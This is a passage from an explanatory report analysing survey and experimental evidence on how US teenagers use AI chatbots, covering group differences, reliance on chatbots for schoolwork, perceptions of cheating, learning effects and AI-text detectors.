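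What teenagers use chatbots for also differs by race and ethnicity. McClain and colleagues report that 50% of Black, 45% of Hispanic and 37% of White teenagers have used them to summarize an article, book or video, and 47%, 42% and 33% have used them to create or edit images. A good part of these gaps reflects differences in how many teenagers in each group use chatbots at all. Among users, the shares for summaries are about 72%, 66% and 64%, again calculated by division. The gap for news, however, remains large among users. Among all teenagers, 29% of Black, 20% of Hispanic and 15% of White teenagers have gotten news from a chatbot, and among users the shares are roughly 42%, 29% and 26%. Fun is the only one of the eight purposes for which Pew found no statistically significant difference by race or ethnicity.

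Teenagers in households with incomes of $75,000 or more are the most likely to use ChatGPT, but only 7% of them use Character.ai, compared with 14% of those in lower-income households. Use may also depend on where teenagers live. It is 67% in suburbs and 57% in rural areas, a gap somewhat larger than its margin of error of about 8 points, although Faverio and Sidoti show it in a chart without discussing it.

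### Why the groups might differ

Pew reports these differences without explaining them. TheGrio (2026), a news outlet for Black Americans, links the higher use among Black and Hispanic students to overcrowded classrooms and a lack of support and resources, which may lead them to ask chatbots for help they don't get at school. The article doesn't test this idea, and Pew's results fit it only in part. If too little help at school were the main reason, use should be higher in poorer households, but it is lower there, even though heavy use for schoolwork is more common. A shortage of teachers' time also wouldn't explain why Black teenagers are especially likely to get news from chatbots. Scientific American points out a similar racial pattern among adults, most of whom are no longer in school.

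In a Spokesman-Recorder article, the cognitive psychologist Brian Stone says that some schools and teachers are introducing AI while others are not. Students whose teachers assign work with a chatbot will naturally be more likely to use one. This may also explain some of the gaps in use, but nobody can check, because Stone was describing schools in general and Pew has published nothing on whether the surveyed teenagers' schools provide or encourage chatbots.

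Time online could also help explain the racial difference in chatbot use, but it can't explain the income difference. Faverio and Sidoti found that 55% of Black and 52% of Hispanic teenagers say they are online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teenagers, and people who are always online have more occasions to open a chatbot. But teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 are less likely to use chatbots than those in households with $75,000 or more, even though more of them say they are online almost constantly (54% compared with 35%).

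Researchers who study digital divides such as this income gap look at people's access to technology, their skill in using it and the benefits they get from it. According to research reviewed by Vanhoffelen and colleagues, better-off people are more confident that they can use AI, partly because people they know recommend it. This would fit Pew's finding on ChatGPT, but not its finding on Character.ai. Vanhoffelen and colleagues' own survey found no significant link between family status and use of My AI, but it was a weak test because most of the students placed their families fairly high on the social ladder.

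These explanations remain untested on Pew's data. A proper test would compare, for example, Black and White teenagers of the same age, with similar household incomes and at similar schools. Pew's published tables break down results by one trait at a time, so they can't show whether the higher use of Character.ai among Black teenagers and among those in lower-income households comes largely from the same teenagers. The sample included only 279 Black teenagers, so dividing them by income would leave groups too small for precise results.

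### Confidence and skill

Pew also asked chatbot users how confident they are in their ability to use them. Of all teenagers, 26% are extremely or very confident, 31% are somewhat confident and 7% are not too or not at all confident. The remaining 36% don't use chatbots. Among users alone, 41% are extremely or very confident.

Among Black teenagers, 37% are highly confident, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of White teenagers. Black teenagers are also more likely to use chatbots, but that explains only part of the difference. Among chatbot users, about 54% of Black teenagers are highly confident, compared with around 40% of Hispanic and White teenagers.

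McClain and colleagues present these results under the heading of AI literacy, but the question measures how teenagers rate their own ability. It also doesn't define that ability, which matters because noticing that ChatGPT's answer is wrong can take a lot of skill, while typing in a question takes almost none. A teenager might feel very confident because they have never noticed a chatbot make a mistake.

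*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their own knowledge of generative AI, and of how well they monitor their own thinking, did not predict how they worked with a chatbot during a science task or how well they did on the task. A workshop clearly changed how students worked with the chatbot but barely changed their self-ratings. The researchers caution that failing to find a connection doesn't prove that none exists. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mismatch between self-reported and objectively measured AI literacy.

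People can misjudge how much AI helps, as well as their own abilities. In an experiment described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group expected AI to raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students in the other group, most of whom had used AI in an earlier session, expected only 3.0 points. Experience seems to have made their expectations more realistic. If the same happens with chatbots in general, regular users' confidence may be more accurate than beginners', but Pew has not published confidence by frequency of use.

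Confidence in using chatbots may also go together with trust in what they write. *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men*, a research review, cites an Australian study in which 74% of young men and 56% of young women felt confident using AI tools. It also reports that boys and young men are more likely to consider AI-generated information reliable. People who trust the answers more may check them less. The higher confidence of Black teenagers in Pew's survey could reflect greater skill, greater trust or more practice.

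## How much schoolwork is done with chatbots

Fifty-four percent of US teenagers have used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, but most of them say they do only some or a little of their schoolwork this way. McClain and colleagues also asked the teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork whether they had used one for each of three tasks and how helpful chatbots had been.

| Question | Answer | All teens | Teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork |
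|---|---|---|---|
| How much schoolwork | All or most | 10% | 19% |
| | Some | 21% | 39% |
| | A little | 23% | 42% |
| | None | 45% | – |
| Which tasks | Researching a topic | 48% | 89% |
| | Solving a math problem | 43% | 79% |
| | Editing something they wrote | 35% | 64% |
| How helpful | Extremely or very | 26% | 47% |
| | Somewhat | 25% | 46% |
| | Not too or not at all | 3% | 6% |

In a class of 25, two or three students do most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and about eleven do none of it that way. Only 3% of teenagers chose the top answer, "all or almost all."

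The phrase "with the help of" covers very different habits. A girl who solves every algebra problem herself and then has ChatGPT check the answers does all her algebra with its help, and so does a classmate who pastes in the questions and copies out the solutions. Responses also reflect the share of schoolwork done with chatbots, not the amount. A student who uses a chatbot for both of her assignments in a week would answer "all," while one who uses it for eight out of twenty would probably answer "some."

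The list of tasks has a similar problem. "Solving a math problem" could mean getting a hint about the first step or getting the final answer. Pew also left out several common uses, such as brainstorming and drafting an essay. Most students who use chatbots for schoolwork have used them for at least two of the three tasks, since the shares in the right-hand column add up to 232%, or an average of 2.3 tasks each.

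### Helpful for what?

Pew asked how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork," and 26% said extremely or very helpful. The question doesn't measure how much students learned, since a chatbot that writes a student's entire lab report helps complete it even if the student learns no chemistry.

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a later survey, asked more directly about learning. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from April 30 to May 14, 2026. Of those who use AI for schoolwork, 66% agreed that it helps them understand the work, "not just finish it faster." But 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, and 38% said they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available.

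Students may not be good judges of how much they learn with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates who had access to AI while studying did better on a test than those without it, yet both groups rated their own knowledge about the same. To find out what students learn, researchers need to test them without AI.

### The income gap

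Teenagers in lower-income households are less likely to use chatbots, but more likely to rely on them for most of their schoolwork. The table combines figures on overall use from Faverio and Sidoti with the February figures on schoolwork. Pew did not publish the last column, which comes from dividing the rounded percentages in the other two.

| Household income | Use chatbots | Do all or most schoolwork with them | The same, as a share of chatbot users |
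|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 20% | about 36% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 15% | about 25% |
| $75,000 and over | 66% | 7% | about 11% |

More than a third of chatbot users in the lowest income group do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, compared with about a ninth in the highest. Rounding could shift these shares by only a point or so. Sampling error matters more, because the lowest group had just 300 teenagers. Even so, the 13-point gap between 20% and 7% is about twice its margin of error. McClain and colleagues treat the lowest and middle groups as similar.

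Part of the gap among users may arise because less interested teenagers in poorer households never start using chatbots, which would make the remaining users keener on average. This can't explain the whole gap, because it is also large among all teenagers, including those who never use chatbots. Pew has not published how many teenagers in each income group have used chatbots for schoolwork at all.

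### Race and ethnicity

The racial pattern is similar. According to McClain and colleagues, 18% of Black, 16% of Hispanic and 6% of White teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots. The groups differ less in whether they have ever used chatbots for schoolwork, which 60% of Black, 62% of Hispanic and 49% of White teenagers have done. Among those who have, about 30% of Black, 26% of Hispanic and 12% of White teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork that way (again calculated from rounded figures).

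Black and Hispanic teenagers also find chatbots more useful than White teenagers do. Of all Black teenagers, 38% say chatbots have been extremely or very helpful for completing schoolwork, as do 32% of Hispanic and 22% of White teenagers. It is unclear whether finding chatbots helpful leads students to rely on them or the reverse.

### Who else could help

One possible explanation is that some students have nobody else to ask. A family with money can pay a tutor, and a parent who works regular hours may be home to help with homework. Students without that help can use the free version of ChatGPT at any hour.

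Direct evidence is scarce. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would turn to a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult. Common Sense Media got a lower figure when it asked teenagers what they usually do first when they are stuck. In that survey, 10% chose an AI app or tool, 26% ask a teacher or parent, 25% try to work it out alone, 14% ask a friend, and 12% search the internet, where an AI summary may appear. These are national figures, so they don't show whether the explanation is right. To test it, researchers would need to compare chatbot use between students who have a tutor or an available parent and students who don't.

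School rules could also matter. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, Prothero's March 2026 article on a survey by the research organization RAND, reports that students use AI more heavily for schoolwork if their school allows it and they are not worried about its effect on their thinking. This is only a correlation, and rules could explain the income gap only if they were effective and schools with poorer students were more permissive. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had found an AI tool blocked at school, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device to get around the block.

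The amount and type of schoolwork may differ between students. Those who get less homework, or assignments that a chatbot can easily complete, could answer "most" after making fewer requests. Pew has published nothing on how much homework the teenagers had or which courses they were taking.

The groups that rely most on chatbots for schoolwork are also online the most, so time online fits both the racial and income gaps here. For overall chatbot use, it could help explain the racial gap but not the income gap. Discussing chatbot use in general in TechCrunch's *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*, Michelle Faverio of Pew noted that Black and Hispanic teenagers are also more likely to use some social media sites, but she called it "tough to speculate" about the reasons. Time online alone wouldn't explain why a student uses a chatbot for most of her homework.

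### Why 13%, 26% and 54% are not a trend

Pew had asked teenagers about AI and schoolwork twice before, but only about ChatGPT. In 2023, 13% said they had used it for schoolwork. In fall 2024 the share was 26%, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*, which drew on a survey of 1,391 teenagers from the same panel. The two figures are comparable and show that use doubled in a year.

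The 54% from 2025 does not show that use doubled again, because the 2025 question covered every chatbot and the 2024 question covered only ChatGPT. A student who had used only Gemini for a history project would have answered no in 2024 and yes in 2025 without changing anything. Pew also presented the question differently in 2025, when schoolwork was one of eight purposes listed for chatbot users. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*, an article for Entrepreneur, compared the two years directly and described the 54% as "double the rate from just one year ago."

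The share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork almost certainly grew from 26%. In 2025, 64% of teenagers used some chatbot and 59% used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of that 5% got help with schoolwork, about 49% of teenagers used a chatbot for schoolwork and also used ChatGPT for something. Some of them may have used ChatGPT only for fun and another chatbot for homework, so 49% is not an estimate of ChatGPT use for schoolwork. But the share could have stayed at 26% only if nearly half of that 49% didn't use ChatGPT for schoolwork, which is hard to believe.

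In Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, Black, Hispanic and White teenagers were about equally likely to have used ChatGPT for schoolwork. By 2024, 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers had done so, compared with 22% of White teenagers, even though White teenagers were more likely to have heard of ChatGPT. The 2024 survey found no difference by household income. But it asked whether teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, not how much of their schoolwork they did with it, so the income gap found in 2025 may not be new.

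In 2024, 54% of teenagers told Pew that using ChatGPT to research new topics was acceptable, but only 29% approved of using it to solve math problems and 18% of using it to write essays. A year later, 43% had used a chatbot to help with a math problem. Opinions may have changed, and some students who object to having a chatbot solve a problem may still accept its help.

### Newer surveys of students

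*More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) compares surveys of RAND's American Youth Panel from May and December 2025. Over those seven months, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to about 60% in high school. Pew surveyed teenagers between these two surveys, in September and October, so its 54% figure was probably out of date by the time Pew published it in February.

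The most recent national figure, from Common Sense Media's spring 2026 survey, is higher still, with 70% of teenagers saying they use AI tools for schoolwork. The 16-point difference from Pew's figure isn't a reliable measure of growth, because Common Sense Media's definition of AI tools included writing assistants such as Grammarly, which many students would not call a chatbot. About a third of its respondents also came from an opt-in sample, which NORC adjusted to match its probability panel. The margin of error is 4.3 points.

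Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), the press release for the survey, discloses that the organization's Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. The release also says the institute has full editorial independence.

Students' worry about AI has grown along with their use of it. In RAND's surveys, the share concerned that AI harms their critical thinking rose from 55% in February 2025 to 65% in December among high school students, and from 48% to 68% among middle school students. Students who don't use AI are more critical of it. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, 78% of them said that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Heather Schwartz of RAND cautioned in Prothero's article that thinking AI harms your critical thinking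 "isn't proof" that it does.

Many students don't know what their school allows. Only about a third of middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a rule on AI for homework. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that just 9% of middle school and 7% of high school students said their school permits it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 33% said their school allows AI and they understand the rules, 23% said it bans AI, and 9% said it seems to have no rules. The remaining 35% did not know or did not understand the rules. RAND asked specifically about homework, which may be why so few of its respondents said their school permits AI. Education Week (2026) reports that teenagers lack the guidance they want on using AI responsibly, based on Pew's survey and another of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 by Britebound, a nonprofit that helps students plan for life after school.

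### What happens on a test without AI

Surveys can't show whether chatbots help students learn, because students who use them differ from those who don't in many other ways. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by giving AI to students at random.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with high school students. About 1,000 students in Turkey took part. Some practiced math with unrestricted access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and others practiced without AI. According to a summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the students with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without it. If the students without AI averaged 60 points on that exam, the GPT-4 group would have averaged about 50.

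Contractor and Reyes got a more favorable result from 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running the newer GPT-4o. On a test right afterward, without AI, this half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other half, which scored 56.3%. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, which could more easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that rule-breaking by some students in the AI group on the first test accounts for about a fifth of the first gain. They saw no violations on the second test.

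Researchers usually express such gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. The first gain was 0.28 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. But many of those experiments tested AI that researchers had modified for teaching, so the average does not describe the effect of using ordinary ChatGPT at home.

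Besides using different models, the two experiments set different tasks. Bastani and colleagues tested math practice, where students learn mostly by working through the steps, while the Middlebury students had to understand a reading and write about it. The Middlebury students also had a fixed 35 minutes, and most used all of it. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student whose chatbot finishes the worksheet in five minutes can stop working.

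Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which found that the students who lost ground on exams after using AI were mainly those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as those without it scored just as well.

### Less time on word problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside experiments, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online math program. They compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were getting faster at math, or the program had become easier to use, the time they spent on both kinds of problems should have fallen.

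The time students spent fell only for word problems. By the third quarter of 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, high school students were spending 31% less time on word problems, relative to graph problems, than before. The drop was 27% for college students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change in fifth grade. This fits with older students having more freedom to use chatbots.

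To see whether students also knew less, the researchers looked at a math placement test for students entering college. On randomly assigned questions in supervised sessions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who used to have a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about 53%. In unsupervised sessions, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from a chatbot during the test.

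This is strong evidence that many students use AI on math problems they are supposed to solve themselves, but weaker evidence that they learn less as a result. The researchers could not see who used AI, and they analyzed study times and placement tests from different groups of students. The estimated drop in odds is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

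### Answers or tutoring

Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. Students who practiced with it scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than those who used unrestricted GPT-4. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, in which researchers steered some students toward learning with an AI tool instead of having it do the work. In four of them, those students did better on later tests. In one of the other two, written guidelines led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

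At Middlebury, students chose how to use ChatGPT. The few who used it only to do the work for them turned in much better essays than the students without AI, but their advantage was gone when they wrote a second essay on their own a week later. This group was 9% of the AI users, or about half a dozen people, so the result is very weak evidence.

Some companies build AI specifically for tutoring. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested one such model with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. The model drafted messages to students who needed help with math, and a human tutor checked each draft before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. Students who got this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. The result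 is encouraging, but the trial was small, the model's developers ran it, and students used the model only under a tutor's supervision.

Other trials compare two versions of the same tutor. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all 1,047 high school students in a Python course in Taipei had an AI tutor, and the researchers varied only how the program chose practice problems. Such a trial can help improve a tutor, but it can't show whether students learn more with one than without. Results may also depend on the subject. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI and math learning, suggests that word problems may suit language models better than geometry, where a model has to deal with diagrams.

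Few American teenagers use an AI tutor. In Common Sense Media's survey, 14% of those who use AI for schoolwork use a tutoring tool such as Khanmigo, while 68% use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A general chatbot can also give hints, and 77% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork get help without a direct answer, for example by brainstorming (45%), checking finished work (43%) or getting feedback on an answer they wrote first (40%).

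Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% get answers from it. The press release counts all of them as handing off critical thinking, even the 35% who correct or improve the answer using what they know. A clearer case is the 25% who use an answer exactly as it comes, or about one in six of all teenagers. Since 77% of those who use AI for schoolwork sometimes ask only for help, at least 40% must do that at some times and get answers at others.

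## How common teens think cheating with chatbots is

Pew asked teenagers how often, as far as they knew, "students at your school use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots to cheat on their schoolwork." It did not ask whether they had used a chatbot to cheat themselves, and it did not tell them what counts as cheating. The question went to the 1,256 teenagers who had heard of chatbots and were not homeschooled.

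| Answer | All teens | Teens who got the question |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 13% | 15% |
| Very often | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat often | 25% | 28% |
| Rarely | 10% | 12% |
| Never | 3% | 4% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% |
| Did not get the question | 12% | – |

McClain and colleagues report that 34% of teenagers say students at their school cheat with chatbots extremely or very often, and 59% say it happens at least somewhat often. Another 14% say rarely or never (the rounded rows add up to 13%). Among only the teenagers who were asked the question, 67% said at least somewhat often (15% + 24% + 28%). This figure better reflects what students in ordinary schools believe, because the teenagers it leaves out either have no schoolmates to judge or have never heard of chatbots.

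### An opinion about a school

The 59% figure reflects teenagers' views of cheating with chatbots at their school. The share of teenagers who cheat, or the share of schoolwork that students cheat on, could be far lower.

In a high school with 2,000 students and a 180-day year, there would be about 11 cases of chatbot cheating a day if every student cheated once a year, and 40 a day if 40 students cheated every day and nobody else did. A well-informed student could fairly answer "very often" in either case. But in the first case every student cheats and almost all the work is honest, while in the second only 2% of students cheat.

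Few students know how common cheating with chatbots is. Most homework happens out of sight, so teenagers have to go by what friends tell them, what they see in class and what they hear in group chats. They are more likely to hear about a classmate who got an A for a ChatGPT essay than about one who wrote her own. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, but only 17% of those asked chose it.

In a chart title, Pew reports that about six in ten teenagers think students cheat "at least sometimes." That wording is looser than the answers counted, which start at "somewhat often." A teenager who chose "rarely" might well agree that cheating happens sometimes.

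The headline of Small's Entrepreneur article said that 60% of teenagers call AI cheating "normal" at their school, and the line below it said classmates "routinely" cheat, but Pew's answer options included neither word. The Star's reprint of a New York Times article was more careful, noting that Pew had not asked students whether they used chatbots to write their essays. Both articles described the figure of nearly 60% as the share answering "very often" or "somewhat often," but it also includes the 13% who answered "extremely often." Without them, it would be 46%.

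Prothero (2026) answered the title question of *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* with "Well, Not Quite (If You Ask Them)." But the article also wrongly said that a third of students think cheating with chatbots happens extremely often. That share combines "extremely" and "very" often. Most coverage missed that Pew left "cheating" undefined, but YPulse, a youth research firm, pointed it out in *More than half of teens think other students are cheating with AI*.

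### Why chatbot users see more cheating

Teenagers who have used chatbots for schoolwork are more likely to think cheating is common, with 76% saying it happens at least somewhat often at their school. Pew did not publish a figure for the others, but its results allow a rough estimate. Of the 59% of all teenagers who think cheating is common, about 41 percentage points come from those who have used chatbots for schoolwork (0.76 × 0.54), which leaves 18 from the rest. The others who got the question make up between 34% and 41% of all teenagers, depending on how many homeschooled teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, so roughly half of them think cheating is common.

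Teens who use chatbots may see more of the cheating. A student who does homework with ChatGPT probably has friends who do the same, and may recognize its style when a classmate reads an essay aloud. The student may also go to a school where students use chatbots heavily, which would make him or her more likely both to use one and to be right that cheating is common.

Or a teenager may assume that others behave as he does. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, a term from a 1977 paper by Lee Ross and colleagues. In one experiment, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Both the students who agreed and those who refused expected most others to make the same choice. A teenager who has pasted a chatbot's answer into a worksheet may likewise assume that most people do.

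Researchers can't separate these explanations using Pew's data. They would need to compare users and non-users at the same school, but Pew surveyed one teenager per family nationwide, so few of them can have been schoolmates.

People also misjudge their peers for reasons unrelated to their own behavior. Studies have repeatedly found that college students overestimate how much their classmates drink, partly because drunk students are easier to notice and remember than sober ones. If the same is true of cheating, the 59% reflects some exaggeration. This could matter because, according to Vox, students who think everyone around them is cheating tend to find it more acceptable.

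### What students admitted before and after ChatGPT

To tell whether teenagers exaggerate, one would need to know how many students actually cheat. The longest record comes from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford University that has surveyed more than 350,000 high school students. It surveys them anonymously and asks about particular acts, such as copying from another student's paper or using an unauthorized device during a test, without using the word "cheating."

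Cheating was widespread long before chatbots. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, Stanford researchers Victor Lee and Denise Pope told Spector (2023) that for years 60% to 70% of students had admitted to cheating at least once in the past month. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share stayed about the same or fell slightly. Challenge Success summarized a study of three high schools surveyed both before and after the release, which found cheating "relatively stable" overall, with some changes in particular types.

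In Kappan, a magazine for educators, Lee, Pope and Sarah Miles report on one kind of plagiarism, paraphrasing or copying a few sentences without naming the source. In 2019, between 21% and 30% of students had done this in the past month, depending on whether their school was private, public or charter. In 2023, the range was 25% to 31%. They conclude that AI has changed how students cheat more than how many of them cheat.

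Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) summarizes a follow-up study of 4,354 students at six schools, which again found that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating. The study came out in February 2026, but the researchers surveyed the students about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, well before Pew's survey and before much of the growth in chatbot use for homework. The schools were also not a random sample of American schools.

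Some of the stability could come from how students understand the questions. A student who has ChatGPT write a paragraph may not think of that as copying from a source, since the paragraph didn't exist until she asked for it. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest other reasons such surveys might miss a change: students want to look good, they disagree about what counts as misuse, and they lack shared words for the many ways of using AI. Making a survey anonymous helps with only the first problem.

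### Newer answers

More recent surveys ask about AI directly. According to Lee, Pope and Miles, 49% of students in the 2024–25 school year had used AI to come up with ideas for schoolwork, and 40% had used it to revise or improve an assignment. In that year and the one before, about one in ten reported having it write a whole paper. The article treats this as meaning that AI wrote one in ten papers, which doesn't follow, because a student who did it once may have written all her other papers herself.

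In Common Sense Media's survey from spring 2026, 31% of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork said they get an answer from it and rewrite it to sound like them, and 25% said they use the answer as it is. Rewriting is in some ways more suspicious, since one reason to do it is to hide where the answer came from. Students could choose both, so between 31% and 56% do at least one. Since 70% of all teenagers use AI for schoolwork, that is between 22% and 39% of all teenagers. Not all of them are cheating, because some teachers allow it, but most teachers would probably object to these uses.

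Studies of college students have tried harder to get honest answers by using indirect questions, which let people admit something without anyone knowing. In one common version, half the students get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus a statement about cheating. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, about 20% of the second group must have counted the statement about cheating.

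Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a study that used indirect questions to estimate cheating among more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. It was carried out in spring 2024 and published in *Science* in May 2026. At least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, calls the numbers conservative because indirect questions can't identify students who don't realize they broke a rule. Rismanchian and colleagues cite other surveys using similar methods that put the share of college students who cheat with AI at 20% to 34%. Those surveys don't show whether the students cheated once or many times.

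Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed a math placement test, which provides evidence that doesn't rely on students' own accounts. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised sessions but didn't change in supervised ones. This suggests that students were getting answers from AI when nobody was watching, though the number who did so can't be determined from the difference.

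These figures are all consistent with the teenagers' answers in Pew's survey. If one student in ten has had a chatbot write a whole paper, that is two or three in a class of 25, and the other students may well know about it. The whole class could then say that it happens "somewhat often" without exaggerating. Researchers could test teenagers' estimates directly by asking them how many students out of ten at their school do a particular thing, and whether they do it themselves. Pew published no such pair of questions.

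### One outline under five rules

Suppose a tenth grader asks ChatGPT to outline an essay on the causes of World War I, then writes every sentence himself. Whether he has cheated depends on the rule for that assignment.

| Rule | Did he cheat? |
|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | Yes |
| AI only for finding sources or building a counterargument | Probably, since an outline is neither |
| AI for planning, if the student says so | Only if he keeps quiet about it |
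| AI for planning, but the teacher grades the argument's structure as the student's own | The rule contradicts itself |
| No rule | Nobody has decided |

The first two rules are based on examples that Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, gave in Prothero's article. Robb suspects that where schools don't define cheating, students "are just filling in the gaps themselves" and may not think they are cheating when, by a more objective standard, they are. He watched his son solve a math problem with ChatGPT and couldn't decide whether the chatbot was helping too much.

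The tenth grader could also point out that nobody would have called it cheating if his mother had sketched the outline. Pope made a similar comparison in the Stanford interview, saying that students in focus groups wondered why they couldn't get the kind of help from ChatGPT that a parent or tutor would give.

One district could easily have all five rules. According to College Board, which runs the SAT, nearly 40% of high schools ban generative AI outright, one in five allow it without a formal policy, and 13% encourage it in all classes. Nearly half let individual teachers or departments decide. In Common Sense Media's survey, 28% of teenagers said the rules vary a lot from teacher to teacher, and only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI for schoolwork.

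About half of high school students use AI to generate ideas. A student who knows this could say that cheating happens "extremely often" if their school bans the practice, or "rarely" if their school allows it. Some of the disagreement among the teenagers may therefore come from differences in school rules, which Pew did not ask about.

Students seem to define cheating narrowly. Education Week (2026) reports on a RAND survey of middle school, high school and college students, most of whom did not consider AI use cheating for most tasks. The one exception was getting homework answers. If the teenagers in Pew's survey used the same definition, they were mostly thinking of copied answers, and the 59% is more worrying than if they were counting help with outlines. But people may judge their classmates more strictly than themselves.

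### AI-text detectors

Schools could, in principle, run students' work through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, instead of relying on what students say. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as very predictable word choices, but they miss some AI-written texts and flag some that a person wrote.

Early detectors did badly on both counts. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. In a study that year by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Lee, Pope and Miles quote a student who said teachers had written up other students for AI use when they had only studied ahead. After a false accusation, some students who considered themselves average writers began using AI to alter their own work to avoid being accused again.

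Chirikov told Kapoor that newer detectors are better, but students can now use "humanizers," services that rewrite AI text to look human-written. Chirikov expects the contest between the two to continue indefinitely. AI use is also harder for a teacher to prove than ordinary plagiarism, where the teacher can compare the copy with the original.

Even a fairly good AI detector would be a poor way to measure how common cheating is. Suppose AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 AI essays and 45 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent. If humanizers, which reword AI text to avoid detection, cut the share it catches to 30%, it flags 30 AI essays and the same 45 honest ones. The total drops from 125 to 75, so cheating appears to have fallen by 40% even though AI still wrote 100 of the essays.

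A detector also can't show what the teacher allowed. It would probably pass the tenth grader's essay under all five rules, because he wrote every sentence of it.

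## Emotional support and casual conversation

Far fewer teenagers use chatbots for personal reasons than for schoolwork. In Pew's survey, 12% said they had used one to "get emotional support or advice," and 16% said they had used one for casual conversation. These were the two least common of the eight purposes on Pew's list.

Even so, these percentages represent millions of teenagers. A RAND survey described in AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) was weighted to represent about 42.8 million people aged 12 to 21, or nearly 4.3 million for each year of age. On that basis, the United States has roughly 21.4 million people aged 13 to 17. The 12% who use chatbots for emotional support would number about 2.6 million, with a range of 2.1 million to 3.0 million given a margin of error of about 2 points. The estimate for casual conversation is 3.4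 million, with a range of 2.9 million to 3.9 million. These figures are slightly too high for the group Pew studied, which includes only teenagers who live with their parents.

Pew did not publish how many teenagers had used chatbots for both emotional support and casual conversation, so the share who had done at least one could be from 16% to 28%.

### What the two figures leave open

The survey's phrase "emotional support or advice" is broad. A girl who tells ChatGPT that she feels worthless should answer yes, and a boy who asks it whether to quit the marching band might too, if he takes "advice" to mean any advice. "Casual conversation" is just as broad, and could mean arguing about basketball or chatting every evening with a character who plays a boyfriend.

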